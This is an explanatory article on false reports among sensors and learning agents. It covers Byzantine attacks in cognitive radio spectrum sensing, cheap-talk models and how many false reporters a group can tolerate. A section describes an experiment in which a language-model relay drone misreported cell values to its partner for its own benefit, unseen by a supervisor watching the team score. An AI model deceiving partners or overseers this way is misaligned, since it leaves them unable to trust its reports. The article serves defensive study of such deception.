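# Trust and verification of reports between learning agents

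## Why agents share observations, and why some reports are false

Agents that watch the same environment from different places each see only part of it. By sharing what they observe, they can usually make better decisions together than any of them could alone. Radios, sensor networks, teams of robots and groups of computer programs all work this way. A report is what an agent tells others about its own observation, state or work. It does not have to match what the agent observed, and an agent whose interests partly differ from the others' can gain by sending a false one. Whoever acts on the reports therefore has to decide how much to rely on them.

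Radio engineers have worked on this decision since the 2000s, in a setting simple enough to analyze mathematically. Governments license radio frequencies to owners such as television broadcasters, who leave many of them unused, according to a 2002 report of the US Federal Communications Commission cited in *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (Kallas, 2025). One remedy is to let other radios borrow a channel while its owner is silent. The owner is called the primary user of the channel, and an unlicensed borrower is called a secondary user. A borrower must sense its surroundings and adapt its transmissions to them, and a radio that can do this is called a cognitive radio.

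### Listening for the owner

A secondary user has to find out by listening whether the channel is free, because the owner's equipment exchanges no signals with it. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2015), in *Byzantine Attack and Defense in Cognitive Radio Networks*, write the task as a choice between two hypotheses about the received signal r(t):

- idle (H₀): r(t) = n(t)
- busy (H₁): r(t) = h(t) · P₀(t) + n(t)

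Here n(t) is the noise in the receiver, P₀(t) is the owner's transmission, and h(t) is the channel gain, the factor by which the path from transmitter to receiver weakens or strengthens the signal. A popular test, energy detection, adds up the squared magnitudes of N samples, Σ|r(t)|², and classifies the channel as busy if the sum exceeds a threshold η. The test takes little computation and doesn't require knowing the form of the owner's signal, but because it measures only energy, it can't distinguish a weak signal from slightly louder noise.

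The detection probability is the chance that the radio reports "busy" when the channel is busy, and the false-alarm probability is the chance that it reports "busy" when the channel is idle. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a designer has to trade missed signals against false alarms. Missed signals harm the channel's owner, because secondary users transmit over the owner's signal, while false alarms harm the secondary users, who leave a usable channel idle.

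A single radio is unreliable mostly because of the gain h(t). A hill or a building can block the signal (shadowing), and reflected copies of the signal can arrive out of step and partly cancel one another (one form of fading). In the hidden terminal problem, a radio in such a spot detects no signal and starts to transmit, although television sets a short distance away are receiving the broadcast well.

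IEEE 802.22, a standard for wireless access over unused television channels, leaves little room for such mistakes. Shellhammer's *Spectrum Sensing in IEEE 802.22* reports that the draft standard required a receiver to detect a digital television signal within two seconds at a strength of −116 dBm, less than a hundredth of the power of the surrounding noise. An energy detector can find signals weaker than the noise if it knows the noise power exactly, but Shellhammer's curves show that with an uncertainty of as little as half a decibel, it fails once the signal is much weaker than the noise. Min and Shin state in *An Optimal Sensing Framework Based on Spatial RSS-profile in Cognitive Radio Networks* that one sensor listening once cannot meet the requirement with any sensing technique.

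The remaining options are to listen more often or from more places. Every secondary user must stop transmitting during sensing, so listening more often leaves less time to transmit. In cooperative spectrum sensing, several radios in different places listen at the same time and send reports to a fusion centre, which combines them into one decision that all the radios must follow. In an 802.22 network, the base station is the fusion centre. A hill that hides the transmitter from one radio may not hide it from another. *Collaborative Spectrum Sensing in Cognitive and Intelligent Wireless Networks* (Yi and Liang, 2026) attributes the benefit of cooperation against fading, shadowing and hidden terminals to this diversity of position.

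### Nine radios and a majority vote

A small example shows how much a group gains from sharing observations and how quickly false reports cancel that gain. Nine radios listen to one channel, which is busy half the time. Each has a detection probability of 0.9 and a false-alarm probability of 0.1, and sends a single bit, "busy" or "idle". The fusion centre takes a majority vote, declaring the channel busy if five or more radios report "busy". The 802.22 draft defines its required sensitivity at these same two probabilities. If Min and Shin are right, they are optimistic for a radio listening once on its own.

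Alone, such a radio is wrong in 10% of rounds. For the group, Kallas gives the general formula for a rule that needs at least k "busy" reports out of n, on the assumption that the radios err independently of one another:

Q_D = Σ C(n, i) · P_dⁱ · (1 − P_d)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

Here P_d is the detection probability of one radio, Q_D is that of the group, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i radios out of n. Replacing P_d with a single radio's false-alarm probability gives the group's false-alarm probability, Q_FA. With n = 9 and k = 5, Q_D is 0.99911 and Q_FA is 0.00089. The overall error is ½ · Q_FA + ½ · (1 − Q_D), or about 0.09%. The nine radios together make about one wrong decision in 1,100 rounds, compared with about 110 for a single radio.

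The 0.09% figure depends heavily on the nine radios being independent, so it is what they could achieve if they were well separated. Radios behind the same hill tend to miss the same signal, and Min and Shin note that cooperation helps less as the shadowing at different sensors becomes more alike.

Now suppose three of the nine radios are inverters, which always report the opposite of what they observed. An inverter's report is wrong whenever it sensed correctly, which is 90% of the time, so all three are wrong together in 73% of rounds (0.9³). The vote then fails if at least two of the six honest radios make an ordinary sensing error, which has a probability of 11.4%. The chance of both happening is 8.3%. Failures in rounds where at least one inverter sensed wrongly, and so reported the truth, add 0.4 percentage points, for a total of 8.7%.

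When all four inverters send wrong reports, one error among the five honest radios is enough to make the group's decision wrong. The chance of at least one such error is 41%. With four inverters, the group's overall error rate rises to 29%.

| Inverters among the nine | Wrong decisions by majority vote |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09% |
| 1 | 0.46% |
| 2 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 8.7% |
| 4 | 29% |

Each additional inverter multiplies the error by between three and five. With three inverters, voting on the reports does barely better than one honest radio. With four, it does almost three times worse than one honest radio, even though honest radios are still in the majority. A secondary user would then do better to rely on its own receiver than on the fusion centre.

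### What it is worth to know who is lying

This damage occurs even though no information is lost. An inverter has, in effect, a detection probability of 0.1 and a false-alarm probability of 0.9. Kallas points out that a detector that does worse than chance can become useful by flipping its decision. A detector is uninformative only if it reports "busy" equally often whether the channel is busy or idle. A fusion centre that knows which radios are inverters can flip their bits before counting them, which brings the error back to 0.09% however many inverters there are.

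Once identified, a radio that consistently inverts its reports is as informative as an honest one, so the fusion centre should flip its reports rather than discard them. If the centre excluded four known inverters and polled only the remaining five radios, it would be wrong in 0.86% of rounds, nearly ten times as often as if it had kept the four and flipped their reports.

Knowing only how many radios invert their reports does not reduce the error in a single round. If the fusion centre learns that exactly three of the nine invert, but has no reason to suspect any one radio more than another, it has 84 possible trios to consider. It can still do no better than the plain majority vote, so its error stays at 8.7%. Learning which trio it is would cut the error almost a hundredfold. The centre therefore needs to know which radios invert, at least when the false reporters are this simple. Real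 ones need not invert every time. A radio might report falsely only when that frees an idle channel for its own use, and then no fixed correction recovers what it observed.

### Why signatures and encryption do not settle it

Encryption and digital signatures do not stop a radio from sending a false report. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the report, and a signature lets the fusion centre check that a particular radio sent it and that nobody altered it on the way. Both protect the report only after the radio has composed it, when it is already false. Zhang and colleagues class spectrum sensing data falsification (SSDF), the field's name for sending false sensing reports, as an insider attack because the attacker is a member of the network in good standing. It holds a valid key, so its false reports carry valid signatures.

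A signed statement from the channel's owner would settle whether the channel is in use. Ordinary wireless security depends on such arrangements between transmitter and receiver. Zhang and colleagues explain that cognitive radio lacks them because the owner's and borrowers' systems exchange no signalling, and the borrowers may not require significant changes to the owner's equipment. An energy detector also measures only how much power is present, which doesn't identify the transmitter.

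Signatures don't establish whether a report is true, but they keep strangers from voting and stop one member from sending reports in another's name. They also tie each report to its reporter, which is necessary for keeping a record of who has been reliable.

### Honest errors look like lies

A false report is one that differs from the reporter's own observation, whatever the motive. By this definition, a radio that makes a wrong observation and reports it faithfully has made an honest error. If a radio that inverts its observations makes the same mistake, its report is false but happens to be correct. The fusion centre receives only the reported bit, not the observation on which the definition depends.

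Zhang and colleagues call the two sources of bad reports uncertainty and viciousness, and observe that both have much the same effect, producing reports that are sometimes wrong and disagree with everyone else's. They add that uncertainty makes malicious users harder to detect. Even when all nine radios are honest, at least one reports wrongly in 61% of rounds, so a dissenting vote is normal and not a sign of an attack.

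Suppose next that one of the nine radios is an inverter, with each equally likely to be the one, and that the fusion centre learns after the vote that the channel was idle. Radio 4 had reported "busy". An inverter would do so with probability 0.9 and an honest radio with probability 0.1, but there are eight honest radios and only one inverter. The probability that radio 4 is the inverter is therefore 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.089), or 53%. Even when a report is proven wrong, the odds that the radio that sent it is the inverter are only about even. In practice the fusion centre can check reports only against the majority's verdict, which any inverters helped to produce.

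More rounds make it easier to tell an honest radio from an inverter, since over ten rounds the honest radio will be wrong about once and the inverter about nine times. But an honest radio with a faulty receiver, or one in deep shadow, can also build up a bad record. The cause may not matter when deciding only how much weight to give the next report, but it matters a great deal when the penalty is exclusion from the network.

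### The same structure elsewhere

Very little of this depends on radio. Engineers use the same arrangement of sensors and fusion centre across wireless sensor networks, and *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026) surveys its use in environmental monitoring, healthcare, transport, industrial fault diagnosis and farming. The two hypotheses there might be "fire" and "no fire", or "worn bearing" and "sound bearing". Kallas adds online reputation systems, where the reports are customers' ratings and the decision is whether to buy. Sellers have a reason to plant false ratings. In a team of robots, one robot's report that a corridor is blocked sends the others another way. If they compete for the same charging station, a robot may gain from making that report even when the corridor is clear.

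In all these cases a designer could have written the reporting rule by hand, but many newer systems learn it. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. The rule it learns for turning what it has seen and heard into actions is called its policy, and is often a neural network. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at once in a shared environment, so each agent's reward depends on what the others do. Yi and Liang describe radios that use this method to learn when to sense and what to report.

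When an agent can send messages, training shapes them like its other actions. If all the radios share one reward for the group's correct decisions, accurate reports tend to bring the most reward. If each radio is rewarded for its own traffic, and reporting an idle channel as "busy" clears competitors off it, training favours the false report. False reports can therefore appear without anyone programming them. The messages may also be unreadable to people, since agents that learn to communicate can settle on signals whose meaning lies only in how other agents respond.

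Software agents that report on their own progress are in a similar position. For example, a program that writes code may tell a coordinating program that the tests pass, and the coordinator must decide whether to build on that report. In the radio case, all nine radios listen to the same channel, so each report is evidence about whether the other eight are true. But when an agent reports on work that it alone has done, there may be no other report to check it against.

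## Deciding what kinds of false report to expect

A defence that works against one kind of false reporter can be useless against another. Flipping the reports corrects a radio known to invert them, but it only turns a radio that always reports "busy" into one that always reports "idle". Zhang and colleagues note that most published defences are designed for one specific attack behaviour, with little attention to how well they would work against others. Before choosing how to combine or score reports, a designer should write down what a false reporter might do, and why.

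### What the reporter gains

The motive comes first because it determines which way the reports will err. A radio that observes an idle channel and reports "busy" may be trying to get the channel for itself. If the fusion centre accepts the report, the other secondary users wait for the next sensing period or move elsewhere, and the false reporter transmits alone. Zhang and colleagues call this exploitation. Instead of exploitation or alongside it, a radio can commit vandalism by reporting "idle" when it observes a busy channel, so that the others transmit over the owner's signal. The vandal may get no airtime, but it harms the owner and gives owners in general a reason to stop sharing their channels.

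Some false reports don't benefit their sender. A software fault might make a radio send "busy" whatever its receiver measured. Such a radio doesn't respond to penalties or adjust its reports to avoid detection.

For a reporter with a motive, Zhang and colleagues weigh the gain from an attack against its risk and what it requires, such as the effort of breaking into the network or coordinating with accomplices. They define risk as the probability of identification times the punishment that follows. A radio that hopes to profit for months has reason to lie sparingly, unlike one that wants to disrupt a single evening.

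### Where, with what knowledge, when and how many

Zhang and colleagues describe an attack by where the agent acts, what it knows, when it lies, and how many other agents also lie.

It matters where a false reporter acts, because a fusion centre receives every report and can compare them all, while in a decentralized network each radio exchanges values only with its neighbours and adjusts its own until they agree. A false reporter in a decentralized network can send a new false value at every step, and its neighbours spread the effect through their own values. It also receives its neighbours' honest readings and knows the rule they use to catch outliers, since it is supposed to run the same rule.

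The least informed attacker knows only its own reading, so an inverter of this kind reports the truth by accident when its sensor errs. Attackers that share readings do this less often. If the three inverters among the nine radios take a majority of their own readings and all report the opposite, they all report falsely in 97% of rounds instead of 73%, and the whole group's error rises from 8.7% to 11.1%. Coordination requires extra communication, though, and it makes the three radios agree with one another more often than independent sensors would, which may expose them.

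Attackers also differ in when they lie. One that lies in every round does the most damage at first and is the easiest to catch. One that lies at random with a fixed probability is harder to catch, but it leaves a steady pattern that the centre can estimate from enough rounds. The hardest attackers to model decide whether to lie based on the current situation. Some lie only when their own reading is very high or very low, and others only when the lie can change the outcome. Suppose that three attackers could hear the six honest reports before sending their own. If they lied only when at least two of those reports were wrong, which happens in 11% of rounds, they would do slightly more damage than the colluding inverters. An attacker may also watch how suspicious the centre has become and behave well until the suspicion fades, a problem that needs separate treatment.

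The number of attackers limits what any comparison of reports can achieve. Most studies assume false reporters are a small minority. Zhang and colleagues warn that false reporters could become a local majority as more personal devices join these networks, and that few researchers have studied this case.

Two settings for each parameter give sixteen combinations, most of them rarely studied. The most common in the literature, and the easiest to analyze, has a fusion centre and a minority of attackers who each act alone and lie at random. A claim that a defence works usually means it works in this case, so a designer who expects colluding or well-informed attackers should look for evidence about those specifically.

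### Two probabilities that describe a lying sensor

Zhang and colleagues use two probabilities to model attackers that lie at random. The first, α₀, measures exploitation and is the probability that a radio reports "busy" after observing "idle". The second, α₁, measures vandalism and is the probability that a radio reports "idle" after observing "busy". If the radio reports measured energy instead of a single bit, it adds Δ to the measurement or subtracts it, where Δ is the strength of the attack.

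The centre sees only the combined effect of sensing and lying. For one-bit reports, the chance that the radio says "busy" becomes

- when the channel is busy: P_d′ = P_d · (1 − α₁) + (1 − P_d) · α₀
- when the channel is idle: P_f′ = P_f · (1 − α₁) + (1 − P_f) · α₀

where P_d and P_f are the radio's true detection and false-alarm probabilities. With 0.9 and 0.1, as in the nine-radio example, familiar kinds of false reporter appear as special cases:

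| α₀ | α₁ | Behaviour | "Busy" when busy | "Busy" when idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Honest | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0 | Always says "busy" | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | Always says "idle" | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | Always inverts | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0 | Exploits half the time | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Subtracting one formula from the other gives P_d′ − P_f′ = (P_d − P_f) · (1 − α₀ − α₁). When α₀ + α₁ = 1, as for a radio that always gives the same answer, the difference is zero and the report is uninformative. For the inverter, the last factor is −1, so only the sign of the difference changes.

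The direction of the lies matters as much as their number. If three of the nine radios always report "busy", the majority vote wrongly closes the channel in 11.4% of idle rounds but misses the owner in fewer than one busy round in 10,000. The owner is better protected than with nine honest radios, but the other borrowers lose chances to transmit. Three radios that always report "idle" reverse these error rates, so the owner suffers interference in 11.4% of busy rounds. The overall error is 5.7% in both cases, compared with 8.7% for three inverters. Identifying these radios helps less than identifying inverters, because the centre can only drop their reports. A majority vote of the remaining six radios is wrong in 0.86% of rounds if the centre breaks ties at random.

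If the centre knows a radio's motive, it also knows which of the radio's reports to doubt. A pure exploiter never changes "busy" to "idle", so its "idle" reports are right 90% of the time, the same as an honest radio's. If it changes "idle" to "busy" half the time, its "busy" reports are right only 63% of the time. A single trust score for the radio would average over this difference, and the centre would give too little weight to the reliable "idle" reports.

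### When interests differ only in part

The two probabilities represent lying as a fixed habit. A learning agent is more likely to adjust its reports to increase its reward, and its reward may overlap a good deal with the receiver's. *Deception in Social Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021), a review of deception in multi-agent reinforcement learning, separates pure-motive settings, where the agents' rewards are either fully aligned or fully opposed, from mixed-motive settings, where they are neither. It concentrates on mixed-motive settings because they are more open to deception. An agent that shares all of the receiver's goals has no reason to lie, and if their goals are completely opposed, the receiver has no reason to listen.

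*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out what happens between these extremes. Its model has one informed sender and one receiver who acts on the message. Sending a message has no direct effect on the sender's payoff, and the receiver can't check whether it is true. Economists call this cheap talk. Wolitzky (2024) sets out the usual textbook version, which needs little mathematics, in *Lecture 4* of a course at MIT.

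Let θ be the share of the next hour during which the owner will use a channel, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. One radio knows θ and sends a report. The receiver then chooses a, the share of the hour for which everyone else stays off the channel. The two sides have these losses:

- receiver: (a − θ)²
- sender: (a − θ − b)²

The receiver wants a to equal θ. The sender wants the others to stay off a little longer than necessary, by an amount b called its bias.

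Exact honesty can't last here. If the receiver believed every report, a radio that observed 0.40 would report 0.40 + b and get just what it wanted. The receiver would then stop taking the reports at face value. Sobel and Crawford looked for equilibria, pairs of strategies from which neither side gains by departing alone, and proved that every one has the same form. The sender divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals and reveals only which of them contains θ. (Their original proof contained incorrect statements. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, repaired it and confirmed the theorem.)

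The boundaries follow from one condition. On hearing an interval, the receiver's best choice is its midpoint. A sender whose θ lies exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the midpoints on either side, or it would prefer to send the other message. Its ideal action, θ + b, must therefore lie halfway between them. Writing the boundaries as θ₀ = 0, θ₁, θ₂ and so on, this gives

θₙ₊₁ = 2θₙ − θₙ₋₁ + 4b

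so each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b.

If b = 0.05, the radio wants the others off the channel for an extra three minutes in the hour, and each interval is 0.2 longer than the last. Three intervals fit, with lengths 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533. A fourth would not, because the increases alone would add up to 1.2, more than the full range of 1. The radio can credibly say that θ is below 0.133, between 0.133 and 0.467, or above 0.467, and the receiver responds with 0.067, 0.30 or 0.733. At the boundary 0.133, the radio's ideal response is 0.183, which is 0.117 away from both neighbouring responses, so it has no reason to misreport.

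Repeating the calculation for other biases, and taking the equilibrium with the most intervals each time, gives this pattern (the typical error is the root-mean-square distance between a and θ):

| Bias b | Usable reports | Boundaries | Receiver's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unlimited | None needed | 0 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.13 |
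| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None | 0.29 |

Reports become coarser as interests diverge, and they become worthless once the bias b reaches 0.25. Even a bias of 0.01 leaves only seven usable reports. A sender that wants high actions can be fairly precise about low values, where its report goes against its own interest, but is vague about high ones.

In equilibrium the receiver is not fooled, and the sender's bias increases its own expected loss too. The sender's expected loss is the receiver's expected loss plus b². At b = 0.05 this is 0.018, about seven times the 0.0025 it would lose if it could prove the value of θ, so a radio with this bias would also benefit from verification.

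Credible reports are more likely when there is more than one thing to report on. Wolitzky presents an example by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller with two goods wants the buyer to take either one. The seller can't credibly praise both but can credibly say which is better, and doing so raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Similarly, a radio that would gain equally from either of two channels might truthfully report which is quieter, even if nobody should believe it about how quiet they are. But Wolitzky points out that the seller's honesty depends on complete indifference between the goods, and even a slight preference could end up determining the report.

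### Assuming the worst or assuming a motive

A Byzantine agent may send anything, including reports that harm itself. A defence built on this assumption doesn't depend on what the agent wants. If it tolerates three Byzantine radios out of nine, it tolerates any three, whether they are faulty, greedy or under an intruder's control. The drawback is that a receiver that assumes the worst about its only informant must ignore it. In the example above, ignoring the sender would give an error of 0.29, while listening to a sender with b = 0.05 would reduce the error to 0.13.

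Cheap talk extracts that value but relies on more assumptions. The receiver must know roughly how large b is, and both sides must have settled on the same meaning for each message. Nothing guarantees that they will agree on meanings, because there is always also a babbling equilibrium, in which the sender's messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. The model also doesn't limit the damage if the sender wants something else entirely.

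The Byzantine model is therefore the better choice when there are many reporters and any of them might be compromised, or when one wrong decision would be very harmful. The cheap talk model fits a small number of informed agents whose goals are stable and roughly known, especially if they also depend on the receiver deciding well. Many systems contain both kinds of agent, and a designer can apply the Byzantine limit to the group while considering what each member stands to gain from its reports.

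*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with an older line of models in which information is verifiable, so agents can withhold it but can't lie. In those models, the receiver mainly has to worry about what agents leave out. An agent whose reports are checked only occasionally falls somewhere between these two cases.

### A relay that keeps the best cells

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which partly shared interests produced a high rate of false reports in teams of agents built from large language models. Two simulated drones explored a grid whose cells were worth −1, 0, 1 or 2 points. In each round, a coordinating agent sent one drone, the relay, a set of target cells with their true values. The relay could also see the whole map. The other drone saw neither the map nor the targets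 and depended entirely on the relay's message. It chose a cell first, and the relay then chose from those that remained.

Both drones had instructions to maximize the team's total score first and, subject to that, their own. Nobody told the relay to deceive. Huang and colleagues ran the four-round exercise eight times, with sixteen reported values in each run. Of the 128 reported values, 72 (56%) were false, and the share in each run ranged from 37.5% to 75%. All eight runs used the same instructions and rewards, so this variation was not a response to different incentives.

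Most of the false reports were small changes, a 2 reported as a 1 or a 1 as a 2. In the first round of one run, the relay reported a cell worth 1 as a 2 and a cell worth 2 as a 0. Its partner took the first and the relay took the second. The other three rounds went the same way, with the partner collecting 1 point each time and the relay 2. If the relay had reported honestly, the partner would have taken the better cell and the team would still have scored 3 points a round. Putting the team first did not discourage lying, because in this run the lies didn't lower the team's total. A supervisor who watched only that total would therefore have noticed nothing wrong.

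Huang and colleagues attribute the deception to a combination of two factors, that only the relay had the information and that it had two objectives. This is plausible, and copying errors would be unlikely to favour the relay so regularly. But they didn't test a relay that had only the team's score to maximize, or one whose partner could check a value, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each factor contributed.

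Cheap-talk theory would predict a warier partner than the one in the published run, which always chose the cell with the highest reported value. A partner that knew the relay's goals would treat "1" and "2" as the same message, "worth visiting", and the relay would gain little by swapping them. The partner was in a weak position on all four parameters: the relay controlled the only channel, knew everything, could lie about exactly the cells that mattered, and was the only reporter, so no vote or comparison among reports could have helped.

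### Matching the defence to the reporter

Zhang and colleagues' comparison of defences shows why designers have to describe the false reports they expect before choosing a defence. Checking each report against the group's decision is simple and works against a few independent attackers, but colluders can corrupt that decision. Comparing radios' patterns of reporting over many rounds can reveal colluders, but this takes more computation and causes a long delay. Penalties work only on reporters that calculate their gains. Over a large area, any comparison must also allow for each radio's position.

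| Reporter | What its reports look like | Defence it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty or badly placed radio | Errors follow its equipment or position, whoever benefits | Estimate its accuracy and weight it accordingly; repair it if possible |
| Inverter | Wrong about nine times in ten | Identify it and flip its reports |
| Radio that always gives one answer | Unrelated to the state of the channel | Drop its reports |
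| Lone exploiter that lies some of the time | Too many "busy" reports, reliable "idle" ones | Score its record, discount "busy" only, remove the gain through penalties |
| Vandal | Too many "idle" reports | Detect and exclude it; penalties may not deter it |
| Colluding minority | Wrong together more often than independent sensors | Compare radios with one another over many rounds |
| Reporter that lies only when it can change the outcome | A nearly honest record | Scoring that anticipates adaptation, and checks at random |
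| False majority | Honest radios appear to be the dissenters | Evidence from outside the group |
| Informed agent with partly shared goals | Vague, or shaded toward its own interest | Accept coarse reports, and bring its goals closer to the receiver's |
| Sole reporter with a private reward | Plausible values with nothing to compare them to | Check against independent evidence, or change what earns the reward |

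## Calculating how many false reporters a group can bear

How often a group decides wrongly depends partly on its voting rule. To find how many false reporters it can bear under any rule, a designer has to measure how much information the reports still carry about whether the channel is busy. The limit is the blinding fraction, the share of false reporters at which the reports carry none. At that point, no rule does better than a guess based on how often the channel is usually busy.

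### The information in one report

A report is informative if a busy channel and an idle one produce it with different probabilities. Kullback-Leibler divergence measures the difference. If P₀(m) is the probability of receiving report m when the channel is idle, and P₁(m) is the probability when it is busy, the divergence is

D = Σ P₀(m) · ln(P₀(m) / P₁(m)), summed over the possible reports m

The logarithm is the strength of the evidence that report m gives for "idle" over "busy", and D is the average strength when the channel is idle. In the nine-radio example, an honest radio is nine times as likely to report "idle" when the channel is idle as when it is busy, so an honest "idle" report adds ln 9, or 2.20, to the evidence for "idle". An honest "busy" report subtracts the same amount. When the channel is idle, an honest radio reports "idle" 90% of the time and "busy" 10% of the time, so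 D = (0.9 − 0.1) × 2.20 = 1.76 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Busy rounds give the same figure by symmetry.

The divergences of independent reports add up, and a larger total makes errors rarer. Nadendla, Han and Varshney (2013) use Stein's lemma to calculate this effect in *Distributed Inference with M-ary Quantized Data in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks*. If the fusion centre keeps its false-alarm probability below a fixed level, its chance of missing the owner falls roughly as e⁻ⁿᴰ, where n is the number of reports and D is the divergence per report. Halving D therefore doubles the number of reports needed for the same protection. This approximation is for large groups, so it doesn't give the exact error for nine radios.

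### Where the information runs out

Suppose that a share β of the radios send false reports and the centre doesn't know which ones. From its point of view, any report comes from a false reporter with probability β. As before, a false reporter changes "idle" to "busy" with probability α₀ and "busy" to "idle" with probability α₁. Averaged over honest and false senders, the probability of receiving "busy" is higher when the channel is busy than when it is idle by

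(P_d − P_f) · [1 − β · (α₀ + α₁)]

If this gap is zero, both states of the channel produce the same mixture of reports, and D is zero too. That happens when β = 1 / (α₀ + α₁). This blinding fraction is smallest, at one half, when attackers always invert their reports (α₀ = α₁ = 1). *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (Kailkhura, Han and colleagues, 2013) derives the limit this way. If radios falsify reports in only one direction, α₀ + α₁ is at most 1, so every radio in the network would have to falsify its report at every opportunity to make the gap zero.

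The quality of the sensors, P_d − P_f, no longer appears in the condition, so better receivers make each report more informative below the limit but don't change the limit. Unreliable links between the radios and the centre don't change it either. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine Attacks in RIS-Enhanced Cooperative Spectrum Sensing*, add error-prone relays, moving users and reflecting surfaces (panels that redirect radio waves), and still find a limit of one half.

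Attackers who make up more than half of the group do best by lying just often enough to keep the gap at zero. If they inverted every report, a centre that knew this could flip the result. If 80% of the radios are false, each can keep the gap at zero by lying with probability 0.625 in both directions.

The limit of one half also assumes that false reporters sense as well as honest ones. Let d_H be the difference P_d − P_f for an honest radio and d_L the same difference for a false one. If the false reporters always invert, the two groups cancel when (1 − β) · d_H = β · d_L, so the general formula is

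β = d_H / (d_H + d_L)

Inverters with poor reception, such as a detection probability of 0.7 and a false-alarm probability of 0.3, would need to make up 67% of the group to blind the centre. Liars who know the truth have d_L = 1, so against the honest radios of the example they need only 0.8 / 1.8, or 44%, which is four radios out of nine. If the honest radios have probabilities of only 0.6 and 0.4, liars who know the truth need just 17% of the group. Better honest receivers therefore do raise the limit when the attackers have a better source of information than the honest radios.

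### Damage before blindness

A group can become nearly useless well before its share of false reporters reaches the limit. If a third of the radios are inverters that the centre can't identify, the centre receives "busy" with probability 0.633 when the channel is busy and 0.367 when it is idle. The divergence falls from 1.76 to 0.15 nats per report, so the centre needs about twelve times as many reports.

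| Share of false reporters | Inverters: nats per report | Reports needed, relative to an honest group | Liars who know the truth: nats per report | Reports needed, relative to an honest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.76 | 1 | 1.76 | 1 |
| 1/9 | 0.91 | 1.9 | 0.83 | 2.1 |
| 2/9 | 0.42 | 4.1 | 0.34 | 5.2 |
| 3/9 | 0.15 | 12 | 0.08 | 22 |
| 4/9 | 0.016 | 111 | 0 | No number is enough |

Most of this loss comes from not knowing which radios to believe. If a third of the radios visibly stopped reporting, the average would still be 1.17 nats per radio. If they instead sent coin flips that the centre couldn't tell from real reports, it would be 0.63, and if they inverted their reports, it would be 0.15.

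### The worst lies an informed attacker can tell

Marano, Matta and Tong worked out the most damaging false reports in *Distributed Detection in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks* (2009). Their attackers know the true state and can choose among several possible reports, not just "busy" and "idle". Ni, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *On the Performance Analysis of Binary Hypothesis Testing with Byzantine Sensors*, write out this kind of model:

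- idle: (1 − β) · f₀ + β · g₀
- busy: (1 − β) · f₁ + β · g₁

Here f₀ and f₁ are the distributions of honest reports, and g₀ and g₁ are those of false reports. The attackers choose g₀ and g₁ to minimize the divergence between the two mixtures. In Stein's lemma this divergence is the error exponent, the exponential rate at which the probability of a missed detection falls as reports accumulate.

Marano and colleagues found the solution by a procedure called water-filling. Suppose that radios report one of four signal levels. From strongest to weakest, an honest radio sends them with probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 when the channel is busy, and in the reverse order when it is idle. The strongest level is then ten times as likely from a busy channel as from an idle one, and the next level twice as likely. If a fifth of the radios are false, the attackers do best in an idle round by starting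 with the strongest level, because an honest report of that level is the best evidence of a busy channel. They add false reports there until its ratio has dropped from 10 to 2, matching the next level's. They then divide the rest between the two levels, which brings both ratios down to 1.8. In busy rounds they do the same with the two weakest levels.

When a fifth of the radios report falsely, the error exponent falls from 1.14 to 0.16 nats per report, a factor of seven. No single false report has to look unusual, because honest radios also send every level some of the time. With only two possible reports, attackers can't spread their false reports over several levels, so the best attack is to send the opposite of the truth, as in the right-hand columns of the table.

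According to the 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues, Marano and colleagues showed that attackers who make up less than half of the system can't fully disrupt it. If the attackers know the truth, that is correct only when the honest sensors never make mistakes. In the four-level example, the limit is 37.5%.

Few attackers would know the true state for certain. Ni and colleagues defend assuming that they do, arguing that an attacker could set up its own sensors and that a defence should not depend on the enemy's ignorance. Their analysis does, however, cap how far the attacker can distort the measurements. The assumption gives designers a safe lower bound on the number of attackers needed, while the equal-sensor limit of one half is closer to what ordinary compromised radios could do.

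### When the centre does not know the strategy

Stein's lemma concerns only the rate of missed signals when false alarms are kept at a fixed level. Kailkhura and colleagues' 2013 paper takes a Bayesian approach, in which the centre knows how often the channel is busy and minimizes its overall probability of error. The fraction of attackers needed to blind the centre is still one half. Below that fraction, the best attack depends on whether the centre has adapted its rule to the attackers.

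Suppose the nine radios listen to a channel that is busy 90% of the time, and the centre still uses a plain majority vote. Three inverters cause an error rate of 8.7%, as before. Three radios that always report "idle" cause an error rate of 10.3%, slightly worse than the 10% from declaring the channel busy every time. An inverter is wrong in 90% of busy rounds, while a radio that always reports "idle" is wrong in all of them. Its reports are correct in idle rounds, but those make up only 10% of the total.

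A centre that knows the false reporters' strategy can change the number of "busy" reports it requires. Against the three radios that always report "idle", it should require three instead of five, which reduces the error to 0.27%. The new threshold corrects for most of the damage because lies in one direction shift the count by a predictable amount. Against the three inverters, the best threshold is four, and the error is still 4.8%. Inverted reports bring the number of "busy" reports for a busy channel closer to the number for an idle one, and changing the threshold can't reverse that.

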